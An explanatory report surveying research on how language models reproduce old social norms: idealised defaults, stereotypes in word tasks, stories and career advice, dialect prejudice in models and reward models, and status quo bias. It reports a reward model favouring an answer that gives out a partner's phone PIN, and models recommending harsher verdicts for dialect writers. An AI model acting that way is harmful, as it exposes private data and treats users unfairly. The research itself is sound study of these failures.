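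The revised version only partly answers this problem. It keeps the old table in an appendix and adds another for temperature zero, in which 30 of 40 samples are exactly 3 and the sample for television equals the average. The prompts may be at fault, because they were phrases such as "number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day", which do not clearly ask for anything. For the new main experiment, Sivaprasad and colleagues used complete questions and 500 concepts. Of the 444 concepts with usable answers and different values for the average and the ideal, 304 (68%) had samples on the ideal side of the average. The main results give only this proportion for each model, and a tendency to give small numbers could also raise it, because many of the new concepts are again undesirable things, such as graffiti and bullying.

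An experiment with an invented hobby called "glubbing" provides much better evidence. Researchers gave GPT-4 the number of hours each of 100 people spent glubbing, with a grade beside each number, and asked it to pick a sample number. The hours averaged about 45. The researchers changed which hours earned the best grades and ran each condition 100 times.

| Hours with the best grades | Average reported by GPT-4 | Mean of the numbers it picked |
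|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Middle | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 calculated the average correctly in every condition, so misreading the numbers did not cause the shift. A habit of answering 3 cannot explain it either. Random grades caused no shift. When low hours earned the best grades, the picks stayed low (40.4 on average) even when GPT-4 was told not to go lower than was likely. However, the shift was almost five times as large downwards as upwards, and one other model, Mixtral, picked numbers slightly above the average when low hours had the best grades.

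GPT-4 also rated short descriptions of people and things, which Bear and Knobe had written for their study of what people consider normal. It rated how average a grandmother is at 6.5 out of 7 if she bakes and is occasionally grumpy, and at 5.5 if she bakes wonderful cookies, knits beautiful sweaters and always wants to see her grandchildren. Yet it rated the second as the better example of a grandmother. It rated a 55-year-old grandmother who goes to casinos and rock concerts well below both. The ratings do not cluster around one small number. They suggest that a request for a typical grandmother may produce an idealised one, even though the same model rates her as less average.

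Sivaprasad and colleagues infer that the shift towards ideals begins in pretraining and that later training strengthens it, but they list its origin as an open problem. In the test of 500 concepts, pretrained models already showed the shift, and it was larger after tuning. For Llama 3 8B, the proportion of samples on the ideal side rose from 61% to 72%. If their inference is right, a model can learn an ideal from older writing and present it as an ordinary case, and developers can add ideals of their own.

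### Different companies, similar answers

A user who distrusts one chatbot can consult another, but this helps only if the second one's defaults differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have many reasonable answers, such as requests for ideas, and compared the responses of many models. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models gave strikingly similar answers, which the researchers considered the more pronounced effect.

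They also collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people assessing each example. Reward models and AI judges matched people's ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. Such judges are least reliable on requests where taste or custom divides people, which is also where varied answers would be most useful.

Similar answers may come from similar pretraining text or from later training data. One open model often wrote about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced this tendency to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. A default can thus come from a small, recent collection, so readers cannot assume that a model learned an old-fashioned theme from old books.

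The similarity between models has limits. In the random-number test, Jang and colleagues found that five other model families each favoured a different number (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1). Pires and colleagues found that models give different answers on whether one should help a person with a bad reputation. Even when one model gives almost the same answer every time, other models may give a different one, so on some subjects asking a second chatbot will reveal an alternative.

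### What is lost with the minority answer

A single reader cannot detect a collapse. Someone who gets a story in which the mother gives up her job cannot tell whether the model writes that story 70% or 100% of the time, and the story itself may be reasonable. The difference appears only when readers compare their stories. Ten friends who did so would typically find three stories with a different arrangement if the rate were 70%, but none if it were 100%, and the mother giving up her job would then look like the only option.

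The opinion polls on working wives show how much information this removes. Suppose a model's probabilities matched the 18% to 82% split reported for 1936. At a temperature of 0.5, fewer than 5% of its answers would approve of a married woman earning money, and at temperature zero none would. By 1969, when approval had reached 55%, a model that matched public opinion would always approve at temperature zero. People who lived through those decades could meet supporters of working wives long before they were a majority, but someone using such a model at temperature zero would see no approving answers until approval passed one half.

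The loss of less common answers matters where several answers are acceptable and people learn from examples which of them are usual. A model should still not reproduce every pattern in its training text in proportion. That text does not represent the population, and a model that imitated it faithfully would repeat its prejudices and factual errors to some users, for example by naming the wrong capital of Australia in 3% of answers.

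A single answer can also contain several views. If a user asks directly whether mothers should work, a chatbot can give everyone the same reply and still explain the disagreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic ask in their rulebooks. Several views are harder to fit into a story, because its author has to decide who stays at home with the baby.

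## Old stereotypes in present-day models

Whether old norms appear in a present-day model's answers depends on what researchers ask it to do. Some ask for its opinion of a stereotype. Others ask for a story or advice, and either leave a person's identity unspecified or change only that detail. Psychologists have added indirect tests, which measure which words a model pairs together or how much text it generates before it answers.

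### Rejecting a stereotype and acting on it

Tests that ask a model for its opinion now detect little bias. One question in a widely used benchmark describes two unemployed people, one Black and one white, and asks which of them didn't work hard enough to keep a job. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 answered 98% of such questions correctly. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 99.7% on the same benchmark for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4 also overwhelmingly disagreed with blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

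Bai and colleagues then gave eight models from 2023 and 2024 two less direct tasks, which covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In the word task, a model gets a list of words and writes one of two labels next to each. In one example, GPT-4 labelled 14 school subjects "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to girls were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it gave to boys were sciences or mathematics. The score is

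share of girls' subjects in the arts + share of boys' subjects in the sciences − 1

which comes to 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 1 means that the labels follow the stereotype completely, 0 means that they show no pattern, and −1 means that they reverse it.

In the decision task, GPT-4 invented profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. It was also more likely to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with Caucasian names for supervisor jobs. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each task, though the decisions were less skewed than the word pairings. When GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, a one-point rise in the word score was associated with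 about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. The researchers had matched the content of the two tasks, which makes a link between them more likely.

Much of this bias depends on forcing the model to choose. When the researchers asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 was far more even-handed and generally agreed that a female student should study science. A forced choice also hides how strong a preference is. In one list, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", which Bai and colleagues consider more extreme than human results. But Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked a 70% option every time, so a weak association could produce the same list as a strong one.

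### Does reasoning remove the bias?

Many models released since then generate intermediate text, called reasoning, before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word task on models from four companies, with and without reasoning. They tested 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original experiment, running the task 50 times for each. The table gives the average scores.

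| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the more informative of the two large reductions, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, which may differ in ways other than reasoning.

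Apsel and Jones also tested words without any social content. People rate "cause" and "restore" as neutral, but writers usually cause damage and restore peace, and the models paired the words accordingly. Reasoning did not weaken these pairings. Apsel and Jones therefore suggest that reasoning brings in values from a model's later training, which covered racism and sexism but not the connotations of "cause". They could not observe this inside the models. If they are right, the stereotype remains in Claude and appears when the model answers without reasoning.

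Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models and found the strongest associations for race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56). Of these tests, the one for socioeconomic status comes closest to old ideas of rank. Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the bias, and stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical decisions. Sorich (2026) evaluated 36,000 short descriptions of patients and concluded that two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, often perpetuated racial and gender stereotypes about common illnesses.

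### Counting the reasoning

The length of a model's reasoning can itself be a measure of bias. In the Implicit Association Test, a common psychological test, people sort words or pictures with two keys. They are usually slower when "Black" shares a key with "good" than when "white" does. In a 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Messi Lee and the psychologist Calvin Lai replaced reaction time with the number of reasoning tokens a model generates.

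*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, a September 2025 preprint by Lee and Lai, describes the method. A prompt told the model to always categorise men as related to career and women as related to family, or the reverse, then asked it to categorise a name such as "Steve". The researchers ran ten such tests on five models, with 20 wordings of the instruction for each test. The table counts the tests in which the unusual pairing took significantly more or fewer tokens than the familiar one.

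| Model | More tokens | Fewer tokens | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| o3-mini | 9 | 0 | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 0 | 18.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 7 | 21.3% |

OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average for unusual pairings. In *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026) summarises the finding by saying that reasoning models take longer to process information that defies stereotypes, "just like humans". But Claude used fewer tokens for unusual pairings in every test about race or gender.

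One objection is that unusual pairings take more tokens only because the model has rarely met them in text. In support of this, all five models also used more tokens when they had to call flowers unpleasant and insects pleasant, which does not suggest prejudice. Lee and Lai reply that people show the same effect with flowers and insects, and that their study measures how efficiently a model handles an association, not whether it holds unconscious attitudes. They present token counts as closer to a model's processing than word pairings, which might only reflect the training data, but token counts can reflect the training data too. The objection matters less for the question of inherited norms, because an inherited norm in a model would look like a statistical habit learned from text.

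Safety training may also explain the extra tokens, since a model may write more when it checks whether a request is offensive. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis because refusals are long, and searched the models' reasoning for discussion of bias. Such discussion took up under 4% of the reasoning of models other than Claude, so it can hardly account for their extra tokens. The search could not cover o3-mini, whose reasoning OpenAI does not release. The topic appeared in Claude's reasoning 88% of the time, and Lee and Lai consider safety training the likely cause of Claude's reversed results. But Claude named the Implicit Association Test mostly when handling unusual pairings, where it generally wrote less, and Lee and Lai leave the mechanism open.

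The comparison between models and people has problems on both sides. Biswas (2025), in *Position*, argues against treating intermediate tokens as the steps of human thought. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption*, reports on an analysis of 109,000 sessions of the human test, which suggests that scores depend more on conscious efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic prejudice. A token count also doesn't measure whether the final answer is correct, since a model can use three times as many tokens to file Steve under "family" and still do it correctly.

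### Stories from 23 models

Stories are closer to ordinary use. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune and colleagues collected about 650,000 of them from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as being elderly, Jewish or poor, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model had to supply everything else. Three AI models then recorded up to 19 characteristics of each character, and the researchers calculated

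lift = share of characters with trait A who also have trait B ÷ share of all characters who have trait B

Lift is a trait's frequency among characters from one group divided by its frequency among all characters. If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 15% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept statistically reliable associations with a lift of at least 2, and 247 people in Britain rated how harmful each one was. The raters considered about 15% harmful.

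Every model produced some harmful associations, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve models linked Jewish characters to financial professions, and ten linked high incomes to being Jewish. In all ten languages, characters with administrative support jobs tended to be women. Larger and more capable models did no better. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute this overlap to similar training data and methods, although they did not test this.

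The stereotype about Jews and money is centuries old. But all 23 models also put non-binary characters in the arts and creative industries, and the label "non-binary" is too recent for that association to come from a Victorian novel. Models evidently reproduce stereotypes from different periods.

The stereotypes a model produces also depend on the language of the prompt. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. In English, models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, while they linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries. A company that tests its chatbot only in English would miss many of these associations.

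Six of the seven researchers work at Giskard, a company that sells testing of AI systems. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables »* (2026) describes it as a specialist in AI security. Giskard benefits if customers worry about bias, but the team released its stories and code, so others can check the results. The study may have undercounted stereotypes, because nine in ten raters were white, and raters living in Britain may not recognise a stereotype that is hurtful in India.

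The lift is also limited, because it can never exceed 1 divided by the share of all characters who have the trait. If 60% of a model's characters were men, the lift for "man" could not reach 2 in any occupation, even if every plumber were a man. *StereoTales* can therefore detect what models associate with particular groups, but not which people they treat as the default.

### Who appears when nobody is specified

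Stories about talking animals are a good test of which gender a model assumes when none is given, because a talking bear has no obvious gender. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue stories about seven kinds of animal whose gender was not stated. In about 23,800 stories, the animal was male in 40.6% and female in 2.2%. The models called the animal "it" in 38.2% and avoided any pronoun or other sign of gender in the rest.

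In *'Virtually Absent'*, Nield (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, while Claude, which wrote the most female animals, made only 4% female. People who continued the same stories wrote female animals more often than the models did. Male animals were almost 19 times as common as female ones in the models' stories, compared with twice as common in 300 popular children's books, according to an analysis Nield cites.

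Melanie Walsh, the senior researcher, suspects that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid bias and have erased female characters in the process. Neutral wording explains why so many animals have no gender. It does not explain why the proportion of females among the gendered animals fell from a third in the books to a twentieth, unless neutral words mainly replaced "she". Preference training and decoding may also have exaggerated the existing male majority. Raising the books' male-to-female odds of 2 to 1 to the power of 4.2 gives about 19 to 1, which matches the models' output. Finkley and colleagues could not inspect the inner workings of most of the models, so they could not test either explanation.

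The unmarked case also affects whose identity a writer mentions, since someone who assumes that characters are Christian has little reason to say so. A result from *StereoTales* fits this pattern. Models generally produced fewer harmful associations about a group when prompted in a language whose speakers mostly belong to it, but they produced more about Christians in the seven languages where Christians are the majority. Le Jeune and colleagues think that the word "Christian" in a prompt brings up a narrower group than the Christian majority, which in English is working-class immigrants from Latin America.

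In stories written by language models, gender can shape a character's life even when both men and women appear. For *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) submitted 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. The men in the stories had plans and ambitions, while the women had feelings, relationships and people to care for. Their newspaper essay illustrates the pattern but is not a controlled measurement of how common it is.

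### Advice to girls and boys

Stereotyped advice from a chatbot can directly affect someone's career. The children's rights organisation Plan International asked ChatGPT 5.3 for advice, posing as a girl and as a boy, and used private browser windows so that earlier conversations would not influence the answers. According to Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish news report, ChatGPT suggested nursing or childcare to girls and becoming a doctor or a firefighter to boys. It also encouraged boys to ask for higher pay. Qué!'s *Detectan sexismo en ChatGPT con consejos laborales y salariales distintos* (2026) reports the same differences in job and pay advice. Doctors have more authority and earn more than nurses, so this advice follows an old ranking of men above women as well as an old division of labour.

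In its weight-loss advice, ChatGPT more often recommended walking and dancing to girls, and strength training and competitive sport to boys. It sometimes warned girls about eating disorders but never warned boys, which could make boys with an eating disorder less likely to recognise it.

Demokraatti does not report how many questions the organisation asked or how often the answers differed, so these examples show that ChatGPT can give such advice, but not how often it does. In the same month, Broderick (2026) reported another study that found a difference over pay, in *Study finds AI gives men and women different salary negotiation advice*.

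### Compared with what?

Whether a model's answers are skewed depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical country, 60% of archivists were women in 1970 and 75% are today. If a model writes 1,000 stories about an archivist there and 600 of the archivists are women, the proportion matches the 1970 figure but is below today's.

| Comparison | Women expected | Verdict on the model's 600 |
|---|---|---|
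| Today's workforce | 750 | Too few women |
| An equal split | 500 | Too many women |
| The workforce of 1970 | 600 | Exactly as in the past |

The model could have matched the 1970 proportion without learning it from old text. If it learned today's 75% and its developers then moved that figure three-fifths of the way towards an equal split, the result would also be 60%. Testing a different occupation could distinguish between the two explanations. For example, if women were 10% of surveyors in 1970 and are 40% today, a model that reproduced the past would make 10% of its surveyors women, whereas the same correction to today's figure would give 46%.

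The right comparison depends on the task. Someone who asks for a realistic picture of a profession needs today's proportions, and a novelist writing about 1970 needs those of 1970. An equal split makes sense when the people are otherwise identical, as Julia and Ben are meant to be. None of the three justifies giving a girl and a boy with the same interests different career advice, because the share of nurses who are women does not show what would suit a particular girl.

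Researchers have used different baselines. Bai and colleagues measure decisions against an equal split, so a model that matched the actual share of men among managers would count as biased. Finkley and colleagues use human writers as the baseline. *StereoTales* compares a model with the average of its own stories, and its raters judged separately whether a pattern was harmful and whether it was common in reality, since a pattern can be both. None of these studies uses past proportions, so none can show on its own that a stereotype is old rather than current. Showing that requires text of known date, as in the experiments that fine-tuned models on novels from different decades, although those experiments had their own problems.

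### When models overshoot

Some answers are skewed against the older norm. In both of Bai and colleagues' tasks, the models favoured gay people over straight people. *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down* (Maier, 2026) describes seven experiments that Raluca Fulgu and Valerio Capraro ran on GPT models in 2024. The models attributed short, childlike sentences with traditionally masculine content to female authors. They also judged violence against women to be far less acceptable than comparable violence against men, even where the severity of the acts suggested a different order. Fulgu and Capraro suspect that fine-tuning for inclusivity caused both results. Simply copying old stereotypes is unlikely to produce the first result, but an older norm of protecting women could contribute to the second.

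Anthropic and OpenAI both trained their models to avoid offence, but in Lee and Lai's tests the models tended to refuse different pairings. Of Claude's refusals, 84% concerned stereotypical pairings, such as African American names with unpleasant words. Of o3-mini's refusals, 85% concerned pairings that contradicted the stereotype, such as the same names with pleasant words, which protected the stereotype.

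Correction also seems to have focused on certain subjects. When the models in *StereoTales* rated how harmful the associations were, they rated those about gender 0.12 points higher on a five-point scale than the British raters did. They rated those about age, religion, immigration, education and income 0.13 to 0.31 points lower. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that fairness research has long concentrated on gender. The differences are small, but education and income were also among the characteristics that produced the most harmful associations in the stories, so a model that checks its own writing is least reliable at judging stereotypes about class.

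Averaging bias scores can hide biases in opposite directions. A model that scores 0.4 on women and management and −0.4 on sexual orientation has a mean score of 0, the same as an unbiased model, although it treats both women and straight job applicants unfairly.

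## Standard language and the speech models treat as incorrect

A user who never mentions race, class or region may still reveal them through grammar and spelling. "She ain't got no time" and "she doesn't have any time" mean the same thing, but many English speakers learned at school that "ain't got no" is a mistake. This judgement reflects standard language ideology, the belief that one variety of a language is correct and the others are deficient. People who held this belief wrote and edited much of the text that language models learn from.

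### How one variety became "correct"

Linguists find no basis for ranking varieties in this way. African American English, which over 30 million people speak, has its own consistent rules. "He be working", for example, means he works regularly, not just at the moment. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) adds that no real community speaks "standard" English, and that people can define it only by contrast with the speech of marginalised groups.

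The history of the double negative shows how a usage comes to be treated as an error. Chaucer put several negatives in one sentence, and standard Spanish still requires two in *no vi a nadie* ("I saw nobody"). Educated English writers had mostly stopped using double negatives by the 1760s, when the clergyman Robert Lowth wrote in a popular grammar that two negatives cancel each other out. Schoolbooks repeated the rule for generations, so a difference between social groups came to be treated as a mistake. Samuel Johnson did something similar with vocabulary in his dictionary of 1755, taking most of his examples from admired authors and labelling many everyday words "low".

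Schools and employers rewarded speakers of the standard language. American teachers often present standard English as a common language that unites their students, but according to Smith and colleagues, pressure to adopt it can harm Black students' schoolwork and self-image. German dialect speakers tend to earn less than speakers of standard German, as Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*.

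Job applicants write in standard English because they believe that others do and that employers expect it, which fits Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. A shared standard also helps people from different regions understand one another and simplifies administration and teaching. But children who grow up speaking something close to it get these benefits without having to change how they talk.

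### Four processes in AI-generated text

Smith and colleagues describe four processes that maintain the ranking of varieties, and they connect each one to things that AI systems do.

Legitimation makes the standard variety seem like the normal and proper way to write. In an experiment with eight non-standard varieties of English, ChatGPT's replies had over 84% fewer features of each variety than the messages they answered. For Jamaican, Singaporean, Scottish and African American English, the reduction was over 96%. Stereotyping links a variety to supposed traits of its speakers. When ChatGPT imitated users' varieties, native speakers found demeaning content in its replies more often than in replies to standard English.

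Appropriation is the use of a group's language without crediting or benefiting the group. For example, the ChatGPT add-on "Gen Z Translator" often produces African American English but presents it as young people's slang. Erasure hides a language variety, as when a system misclassifies a harmless message in a minority variety as hate speech and refuses to answer.

These categories overlap, since dropping a user's dialect from a reply could count as legitimation or as erasure. Experiments have documented many of the model behaviours, but Smith and colleagues infer the wider social effects largely from linguistic theory and research on institutions such as schools.

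### The same sentence in two dialects

Linguists have long used the matched guise method to study prejudice about speech. Listeners hear recordings in two dialects or languages and rate the speakers' intelligence or other traits. If the content is the same, the dialect or language can explain a difference in the ratings.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this method for 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used pairs of tweets. In one pair, the first tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up" and the standard version used "I am". They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race.

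The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. Three of the five words that the older models associated most strongly with African American English ("ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid") were also among the top five used to describe African Americans in 1933. The models' associations agreed most with the 1933 survey, and their agreement with the 2012 survey was close to chance. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models openly about African Americans, the pattern reversed, and all of GPT-4's strongest associations were positive.

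Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden stereotypes are more negative than any recorded experimentally in people. The comparison is uneven, because the people surveyed described a group the researchers named, while the models responded to unlabelled tweets. The resemblance between the models' stereotypes and the 1933 survey answers also doesn't prove that the models learned from text of that period. The 1933 answers were the most negative, so any very negative set of associations would tend to resemble them, and the models could have learned such associations from recent web pages that mock the dialect.

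The dialect also changed the models' decisions. They associated African American English less with jobs such as professor and economist, and more with jobs such as cook and guard. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for the dialect and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants described as guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. These results show that a defendant's way of writing could affect the outcome, though they do not predict real verdicts.

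Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the models' open associations with African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. Their associations with the dialect stayed strongly negative, at −1.15 and −1.03, and did not differ significantly. This supports the view that preference training can hide an inherited norm without removing it, although the two models also differed in other ways.

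### Newer models and other languages

Researchers have found similar prejudice in later models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate. The gap widened when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants, but it did not widen consistently in tests of other Llama models.

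Bui and colleagues tested ten models on seven German dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. They adapted the word task that Bai and colleagues had used for school subjects, asking each model to assign adjectives to two writers, one using dialect and the other standard German. GPT-5 Mini scored the maximum of 1.0 for linking dialect with lack of education. It also made the stereotypical choice in more than 95% of decisions related to education, such as whether a writer should visit a recruitment stall for psychiatrists or one for farmworkers.

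These were again forced choices, so a weak association could look absolute. Some associations have a factual basis, since German dialects are more common in the countryside. But the two texts had the same content, so the dialect version gave no added reason to recommend farm work. The models showed less bias against standard German with random errors than against dialect, so they were not just reacting to unusual spelling. Within model families, the larger version was usually more biased.

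Kondapally et al. and Bui et al. both found that naming the dialect generally increased the bias. Hofmann et al. had found the opposite for race, where mentioning it explicitly produced favourable answers. Bui et al. point out that safety work has concentrated on sexism and racism and largely overlooked dialect. That could explain the German results, but it explains the results for African American English less fully, because that dialect's name also names a racial group.

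The evidence about social class is weaker. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of Reddit posts and YouTube transcripts and had them write the rest. Some texts came from communities about poverty or benefits, and others from communities about hobbies such as golf and sailing. Across 94 features of style, the models adapted only slightly to the two groups. When the prompt stated the writer's status, the models exaggerated the difference on Reddit, making poorer writers' words shorter and richer writers' words longer than they really were.

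With longer extracts, the models came closer to the upper-status style. However, an interest in sailing does not prove that someone is rich, and the models had little difference to reproduce because the two groups' Reddit posts differed little. The posts' average reading levels were 7.04 and 7.18 school grades by one common formula.

### From a message in dialect to an answer in the standard

If a tenant types, "My landlord ain't fixed nothing since March, what I need to do?", a model will probably recognise a request for advice about repairs, but the dialect can affect how it reads the tone. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 tweets and their standard English translations, asking them to label each version positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the two versions got different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. The two least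 consistent models also often gave different labels to two dialect versions of the same tweet, so dialect does not explain all of their inconsistency.

The model then has to word its reply. In another test, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a tweet and asked it to choose between a standard and a dialect continuation. The table shows how often the models chose the continuation in the same variety as the beginning.

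| Model | Match after standard English | Match after African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 89.1% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.6% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 88.6% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.9% | 42.9% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 79.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 75.5% | 43.8% |

All six models chose the standard more often than the dialect, even when the text began in dialect. Gemma's result is uncertain because it matched the dialect 63.4% of the time in the paper's main test. Probability measurements favoured the standard in every model, but they inherently disadvantage dialect because its spelling varies. Writers spell "I'm going to" as "Imma", "I'ma" or "I'mma", which splits the total probability among the spellings.

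Every model's preference for standard English was strongest against double negatives such as "ain't nobody", which Lowth condemned more than two centuries ago. One likely reason for the models' general preference for standard English is that their training text contains little African American English, which makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

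Preference training may already have moved the model further towards the standard. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score possible answers during this stage. The study used software rules to translate 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, into African American English. On average, the reward models were 4 percentage points less accurate at picking the better answer in the dialect. All 17 also tended to score a standard reply higher than a dialect one when the request was in dialect.

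When a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was written in standard English, a reward model correctly favoured a refusal. When the request was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model favoured an answer that supplied a number.

The translation rules may have exaggerated the bias. Speakers of the dialect rated text produced by one set of rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have been penalising awkward writing. On texts written by people, six reward models scored the standard versions significantly higher, and nine scored the dialect versions higher. Those texts were mostly tweets with no request attached, which reward models do not normally score.

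The tenant will therefore probably get advice in standard English, and may be happy with it. The preference for the standard matters more if she asks the chatbot to shorten a text message to her sister. If the model changes "ain't fixed nothing" to "hasn't fixed anything", it has replaced her way of speaking when she asked only for a shorter message. None of these experiments measured how often chatbots make such changes without being asked. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found these corrections hurtful.

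### Understanding a dialect and imitating it

Many people who speak a non-standard variety want standard English from a chatbot, at least for some purposes. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety a model should use in seven situations. Most favoured either standard English or an option to switch. Participants leaned towards standard English for email and were more open to African American English in casual settings such as text messages. An applicant could miss out on a job if a model wrote their cover letter in dialect.

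In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) had 498 speakers of African American English answer difficult questions about short videos, with suggestions from two simulated assistants, one using standard English and the other using the dialect. Participants preferred the standard English assistant (*d* = 0.44), trusted it slightly more (*d* = 0.19) and accepted its suggestions slightly more often (*d* = 0.12).

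Participants gave several reasons in their comments. One said the dialect assistant sounded "like a joke and not natural", and another disliked the idea of somebody who isn't Black programming an AI to talk that way. A third thought it didn't "know how to speak proper English", which suggests that speakers of a dialect can hold the standard language ideology too. Others enjoyed the dialect assistant, and one said its answers "felt more like me talking".

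GPT-4 had translated the suggestions into dialect in advance, so the experiment tested only one kind of imitation. Participants may have been rejecting a poor imitation rather than the dialect itself. In a parallel test, 487 people who use queer slang showed no significant preference between standard English and their slang, so the reaction also depends on which variety is imitated.

Models can write more convincing dialect when they have examples to follow. Sandoval and colleagues asked 228 Black Americans to judge continuations of real interviews and tweets without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On average, participants did not find most of the models' dialect mocking or offensive, though they slightly agreed that Llama 3's tweets sounded like mockery. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the presence of dialect features at 1.18 in GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews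 and only 0.18 in the speakers' actual words, so the model apparently used more dialect than people do.

Caricature can be reduced. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* adjusted the models' internal activity towards the dialect as they generated text. Three native speakers compared ordinary and adjusted continuations of 200 texts without knowing which was which. They marked 35.2% of the ordinary continuations as exaggerated, compared with 5.1% of the adjusted ones.

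Speakers may also want a model to understand their dialect without wanting it to answer in dialect. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. Of these, 71% thought virtual assistants that understand dialect would be useful, but only 48% wanted assistants that answer in it. Spellcheckers for their dialect were opposed by 59%, some of whom explained that they wanted their spelling to reflect local pronunciation rather than an arbitrary new standard. About a third of respondents were active in preserving their dialect, so the survey probably overstates general interest in such tools.

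These preferences are compatible with a chatbot that accepts dialect, leaves users' wording alone and writes in dialect only on request. Smith and colleagues argue that no single behaviour is right for everyone. A model that automatically imitates a user's dialect can stereotype or offend, but one that always answers in the standard reinforces the idea that the standard is the proper way to write. If it cannot answer in dialect even when asked, it also denies dialect speakers a conversation in their own variety, which speakers of the standard get automatically.

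## Advice that favours existing arrangements

Language models can influence what people do by giving advice, as well as how they write by changing words such as "ain't" in a text message. Some advice favours an old norm through its content, as when ChatGPT suggested nursing to girls and medicine to boys. Advice can also favour an arrangement simply because it already exists, which psychologists call status quo bias. This bias would favour a recent reform as readily as an old custom.

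### One policy, proposed or already in force

In one test, a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against requiring the pause. When the question instead says that the pause is already policy and the staffer is considering repeal, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

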